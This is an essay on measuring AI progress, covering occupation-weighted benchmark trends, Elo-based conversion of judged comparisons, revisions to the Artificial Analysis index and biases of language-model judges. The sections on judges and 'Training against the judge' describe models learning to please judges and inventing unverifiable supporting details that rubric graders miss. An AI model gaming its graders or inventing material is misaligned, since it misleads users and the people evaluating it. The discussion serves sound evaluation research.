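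### Rebuilding a trend

Nobody appears to have published a long-run trend in AI capability reweighted by employment or wages. Zeinali and colleagues weighted the scores of five models but did not set out to measure change over time. Patel and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, on the same business questions. They found that the average score rose from 63.9% to 87.2% in about two years, but they did not weight the questions by occupation.

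Mertens and colleagues come closest, because they drew their tasks from O*NET across nearly all job families. Their trend equation has no employment or wage weights, but adding them would probably change little. Success rates by job family range only from 49.8% to 69.0%, and any weighted average must lie within that range. Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most job families, so the pace of improvement would hardly change either. Among text tasks that a language model can plausibly do, the overrepresentation of programming may therefore be a smaller problem than it looks. The survey provides no evidence about the work it left out, such as tasks that depend on opening files or on repeated conversations with other people.

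The pace of progress in that survey depends heavily on the metric. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, a gain of about 0.4 in log-odds a year and a third of the pace on GDPval. But in the same data, the time horizon, or the length of task that models can complete, doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than most of METR's estimates. Success rates in this survey fall so slowly as tasks get longer that a small improvement lengthens the horizon a lot. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer the change in success rates, and a reweighted trend should use it too.

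A gain of 0.4 a year would also give the survey a shallow slope in the ECI, about 0.03 per index point. If the two were equally noisy, the survey would have roughly a tenth of WeirdML's weight, although it covers far more of the economy. The slope may be shallow partly because the workers disagree, as on GDPval.

Reweighting the existing curves would be harder. METR's original tasks are nearly all programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, so most job families would have no tasks. The ECI has more variety, but its stitched scale has no natural unit. A researcher who built a separate scale for each job family would have to decide how many points of legal skill equal one point of programming skill before averaging them, and couldn't work that out from the benchmark scores.

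Using GDPval would be the quickest way to get a first reweighted trend. Its tasks already belong to occupations with known employment and wages, and OpenAI has scored its own models on them from GPT-4o onwards. Researchers would need to publish those scores by occupation, fix the weights in one year, and report the trend with both employment and wage weights. Running newer models would be affordable with a language-model judge. Zeinali and colleagues' judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), about as often as GDPval's experts agreed with each other. With only five public tasks per occupation, though, the results for single occupations would be very noisy. For example, Zeinali and colleagues found that GLM 5.2 matched or beat the expert on four of the five software development tasks, a score with a 95% interval of 40% to 100%.

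## Adding judged work to an index

Reweighting can't produce scores for untested work, so the other correction is to write the missing tasks, have people or language models judge the answers, and add their verdicts to the index.

### From comparisons to a score

Suppose the researcher with 200 leadership problems finds that her judges can't agree on a pass mark but can usually say which of two answers is better. She has an experienced manager answer every problem, and the judges compare each model's answers with his. A model that wins 150 of the 200 comparisons scores 0.75, which satisfies Epoch AI's rule that scores lie between 0 and 1.

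Her win rates also suit the ECI's formula. The Elo system, which chess uses to rate players, predicts a win rate from two ratings, *R* for the model and *R*₀ for the reference:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₀ − *R*)/400))

This is the same S-curve that the ECI uses, with different constants. If ratings rise steadily with general capability, the win rate behaves as the ECI assumes, and the benchmark's difficulty is the index value at which a model's work is as good as the manager's.

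Turning the formula round gives a rating for any win rate *p*:

*R* = *R*₀ + 400 log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*))

If the manager's rating is 1000, a model that wins 75% of the time has a rating of 1000 + 400 × log₁₀(3) = 1191. Ratings have no upper limit, so they need a further conversion before they can enter an index. For the one component of its index that uses comparisons, Artificial Analysis computes

score = (rating − 500) / 2000

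and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. A rating of 1191 becomes 0.35, and because the component has a weight of 15%, it adds about 5 points to an index that runs from 0 to 100.

The 2000 in this formula acts as a second weight, which is easy to overlook. A model that beats a rival ten times for every loss leads it by 400 rating points, or 3 points on the index. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1000, the same lead would be 6 index points.

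### When the reference falls behind

A fixed reference is useful only while some models lose to it. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated models on GDPval-AA v2, its version of GDPval that uses language models as judges, and set the human professionals' rating at 1000. The last two columns of the table below follow from the Elo formula.

| Model | Rating | Implied win rate against the professionals | Implied losses in 220 tasks |
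|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1818 | 99.1% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1638 | 97.5% | 5 or 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1531 | 95.5% | 10 |

The three models' win rates are so close that a few odd verdicts could reorder them, but the ratings imply that Fable 5 would beat Opus 4.8 in 74% of direct comparisons. Rating a model against an opponent it beats 99% of the time takes about 28 times as many comparisons as rating it against an equal, so Artificial Analysis mainly compares models with one another and picks pairs with similar ratings.

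The 99.1% also depends on the judges. If language models prefer text written by language models, every model's measured lead over the professionals is too large, although the measured gaps between models may still be accurate.

Judges also make mistakes, which shrink the measured differences. In September Artificial Analysis began fitting its ratings with Crowd-BT, a method that allows for this. If a judge picks the better submission with probability *q*, then

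observed win rate = *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the win rate that a perfect judge would find. With *q* at 0.9, an observed 70% means a true 75%, and the model's lead grows from 147 rating points to 191. Artificial Analysis reports that the models' order stayed largely the same but the ratings shifted. An index has to take notice of such shifts, because the conversion uses the ratings themselves.

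In the same month Artificial Analysis replaced the human reference with an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It fixed that model's rating at 1600 and rated every other model relative to it. A new reference doesn't change the gap between two models' ratings, but it can move them all up or down together. If every rating rose by 100, a component with a 15% weight would raise every model's index by 0.75 points, although no model had improved.

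Artificial Analysis prevents some of this by freezing a model's rating in the index when it adds the model. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that the rating on the component's own page can still change, so a total calculated from the published figures may differ from the official one. Even with frozen ratings, models added months apart may have faced different opponents and judges.

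### The Artificial Analysis index

Version 5.0.1 of the index, current since November 2026, gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

| Component | Weight | Kind of work | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Business projects lasting several weeks | Panels of language models, by rubric and by comparison |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows across business software | Program |
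| GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents | GPT-5.6 Luna, by rubric |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to open-source software | Tests, and GPT-6 Luna by rubric |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Work at a command line | Tests |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific workflows | Tests |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | Research-level physics problems | Program |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual questions | GPT-5.6 Luna, against stored answers |
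| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Difficult academic questions | GPT-5.6 Luna, against stored answers |

AA-Briefcase is the component closest to open-ended office work. Its 91 tasks belong to four simulated projects, and the model has to find the relevant information in thousands of files such as chat exports, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. One panel of models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) grades the finished files against a rubric. Another (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) compares pairs of submissions, once on quality of analysis and once on presentation. Each verdict comes from one judge drawn from the panel. Artificial Analysis then converts the rubric results into synthetic matches between models so that it can combine them with the two sets of comparisons in a single rating.

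Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index by hand, so a judged benchmark keeps its full weight however noisy it is, whereas the ECI would give a noisy benchmark less weight. The next table groups the weights by grader for three versions of the index. It counts FrontierCode as judged work, although tests do part of the grading.

| Version | Language models judge quality | Language models match answers to a key | Programs |
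|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (June 2026) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 4.3 (September 2026) | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 5.0.1 (November 2026) | 35% | 25% | 40% |

The judged share is higher than it was in June, but its contents have changed. GDPval-AA was the heaviest component in version 4.1, at 20%. Its weight fell to 10% in September, and it left the index in October. No version in the table uses human judges.

Such choices can decide a ranking. In version 4.1 of the index, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 and GPT-5.5 scored 55. If GDPval-AA's ratings were converted the way AA-Briefcase's are now, Opus's lead of 107 rating points on that benchmark added 1.07 points to its index lead, enough to account for the whole margin.

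Changing several components at once also makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index and 50 on version 4.3, while the open-weight model MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 42 to 26. Plotting Fable 5's 60 in June and its successor Fable 5.1's 53 in September would make Anthropic's models appear to have got worse. The harder tests in the new version probably explain much of the drop, but their effect can't be separated from that of the added judged work using the published totals.

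Models that ran on both versions could in principle connect them. A straight line through Fable 5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro gives

version 4.1 score = 22.5 + 0.75 × version 4.3 score

Claude Opus 5 scored 51 on version 4.3, so the line predicts about 61 on the older scale. Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published in August. New graders had raised scores slightly in that version, which may account for part of the 2-point difference. But the difference is as large as the gap between Opus 5 and the two leaders on version 4.3. The index has had nine versions since January 2026, and the errors would add up if several were joined this way.

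### Language models as judges

Artificial Analysis uses language models as judges because human judges would cost far too much for an index that covers so many models. How well they replace experts depends on what they grade. They matched experts on single criteria in *PRBench* but failed on whole answers written by models in *BenGER*.

Deciding whether an answer matches a stored one is much easier than judging the quality of an analysis. Artificial Analysis chose GPT-5.6 Luna to match answers after validating it against human judgment on two benchmarks. A judge of analytical quality is harder to validate because the experts themselves disagree.

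Artificial Analysis has remedies for several known biases:

- To stop judges favouring whichever submission comes first, it labels the two submissions A and B at random.
- To limit a judge's preference for its own model family, it uses judges from three companies. Suppose a judge gives its own family 60% of the matches that should be even. If it were the only judge, the family would gain 70 rating points, or half an index point. If it decided a third of the matches, the gain would be 23 rating points, or less than 0.2. On a separate legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis checked its three judges for such favouritism and found very little.
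- Long answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark outside the index, it reports OpenAI's length-adjusted score, which takes off 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A reply of 4,000 characters loses about 12 points.

A panel of judges can't remove a weakness that all its members share. The rubric judges for AA-Briefcase see the submitted files but not the sources those files cite, and they are told not to fail a citation merely because they can't open it. A model could therefore invent a supporting detail without losing points, unless the rubric happened to cover it. In studies by the legal AI company Harvey, when experts compared two otherwise thorough answers, their choice often depended on which one contained invented material. Artificial Analysis then added a check for inventions to its legal benchmark, which is not part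 of the index. Language models compare the submission with the case documents, and a single serious invention reduces the task's score to zero.

### Training against the judge

A judge's bias distorts the slope of a progress curve when newer models are better than older ones at pleasing the judge.

Companies could train models to please the judges, on purpose or by accident. Artificial Analysis publishes the names of its judges and many of its grading prompts, and most of the judges are commercial products that any developer can use. A company could use those judges' verdicts on a model's business reports as the reward in training, just as it could use an answer key for checkable questions. The model might learn better analysis, but it would also learn habits that judges reward and clients don't, such as putting a confident summary on top of weak figures. If those habits alone raised its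 win rate against an equally good rival from 50% to 60%, the model would gain half an index point.

Version 4.3 raised the share of weight on components with private questions or answers from 40% to 45%, partly to prevent gaming. Private tests stop companies from training on the tasks themselves, but companies can still train on similar tasks with the same judges.

An automatic judge can start to disagree with human graders even if nobody trains against it. The automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index matched human graders on older models but passed more than twice as many of Claude Opus 4.8's projects as the human graders did. A curve that used human grades for the older models and the automatic judge's grades for Opus 4.8 would have shown the difference as progress.

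If the judge is too lenient, the quickest fix would be to have people recheck only the 45 of 240 projects it passed. This would take about 26 hours instead of about 140. It would miss good work that the judge wrongly failed, but that loss is probably small.

Judge models can also become unavailable. During version 4.0, Artificial Analysis had to replace two grader models because their maker withdrew them. For one older benchmark, it chose an open-weight model to simulate the customer, so that the same version would stay available. An open-weight judge would likewise stay available over a long series of scores, but it would be easier to train against, since anyone could run it without limit.

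### Open-ended evaluations and existing human judges

In an essay for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham welcomes CRUX, a group of researchers who test AI in real settings where nobody can define success neatly or grade it automatically. CRUX also collects earlier one-off experiments of this kind. In one, Burnham's colleague Anson Ho tried to have AI systems do his job. The tasks included rebuilding the interactive web interface of a complex economic model, and analysing a dataset and writing a publishable article about the results.

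Experiments like Ho's can include the unclear goals and half-finished materials that benchmark builders usually remove. But they are hard to add to an index, because each one tests few models on a task that may never be run again. If only three models attempted a task, fitting the ECI would mean estimating the task's difficulty, slope and noise from three scores, with no data left to check the estimates.

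Repeating the same assignment with each new generation of models would help. The organisers would have to keep the brief, the materials and the acceptance criteria fixed, which is difficult for real work. For example, writing an article about a dataset is no longer a fair test once someone has published such an article.

The other option is to use people who already judge human work, as happened at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Burnham says the marking of AI solutions there went so smoothly that few people remarked on how unusual it was. The Olympiad gives up to seven points for each of six problems, so dividing the total by 42 gives a score between 0 and 1.

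The problems change every year, but the students could be used to compare results across years. If each year's several hundred competitors are about equally strong, an AI system that outscored 80% of them one year and 95% the next has improved, even if the second set of problems was harder. Examiners use the same reasoning when they compare two exams taken by similar groups of students. The comparison stops working once AI systems outscore every student.

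Most of the other competitions Burnham suggests would give less information. If a short-story prize has 500 entrants and one winner, a model whose stories were always among the ten best would still lose in most years. Publication in law reviews is a steadier standard, but editors could change it as AI submissions increase. The judges would also need to know that some entries came from AI systems without knowing which ones, and organisers might not agree to that.

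### Price and the missing past

The ECI takes little effort to produce, partly because it uses existing scores. Ho and colleagues present this as an advantage over Elo-based rankings, which need people to supply comparisons. Adding judged work to the index loses much of that advantage.

Rating a model precisely with human judges takes a lot of time. Placing a model within 50 points of its true rating, with 95% confidence, takes about 190 comparisons against equally strong opponents if the judges make no mistakes. It takes about 450 if they pick the better work only 82% of the time, as GDPval's experts may have done. GDPval comparisons took over an hour each, so 450 of them would take about a quarter of a working year for one model. Even then, the error on a component with a 15% weight would be about 0.4 index points. Judging three times as many models takes three times as long, so organisers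 will tend to test only the best models, and judged benchmarks will have few models in common with the rest of the index.

Running the models is expensive too. Version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index cost an average of $3.26 per task to run with GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 with Claude Fable 5.1, although both models scored 53.

A new judged benchmark also enters a stitched index when its difficulty is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of a benchmark so new that almost every model scores near zero, because all the scores lie on the flat part of the S-curve. The estimate should improve as models begin to succeed, but that can take a year or more.

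Judged scores for old models are the hardest to get. Correcting the curve around 2024 would require running several models from 2023 and early 2024 on today's judged tasks. Anyone can still download the open-weight ones, but the best models of 2023 belonged to companies that can withdraw them. Many of the old models would also fail every task in a benchmark like AA-Briefcase, and we can't measure how fast models were improving if they all score zero.

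Comparisons would work better here than pass marks, since a judge can still say which of two unacceptable reports is less bad. The verdicts would probably be noisier, and they might measure little more than the ability to follow instructions and produce a file that opens. Where nobody can run the old models, the early part of the curve will still depend on answer keys. Later parts can use judged work if benchmark organisers store what the models produce. If the researcher keeps every model's answers to her 200 leadership problems, a judge in 2030 can compare them with that year's answers, even if the companies have withdrawn the models that wrote them.
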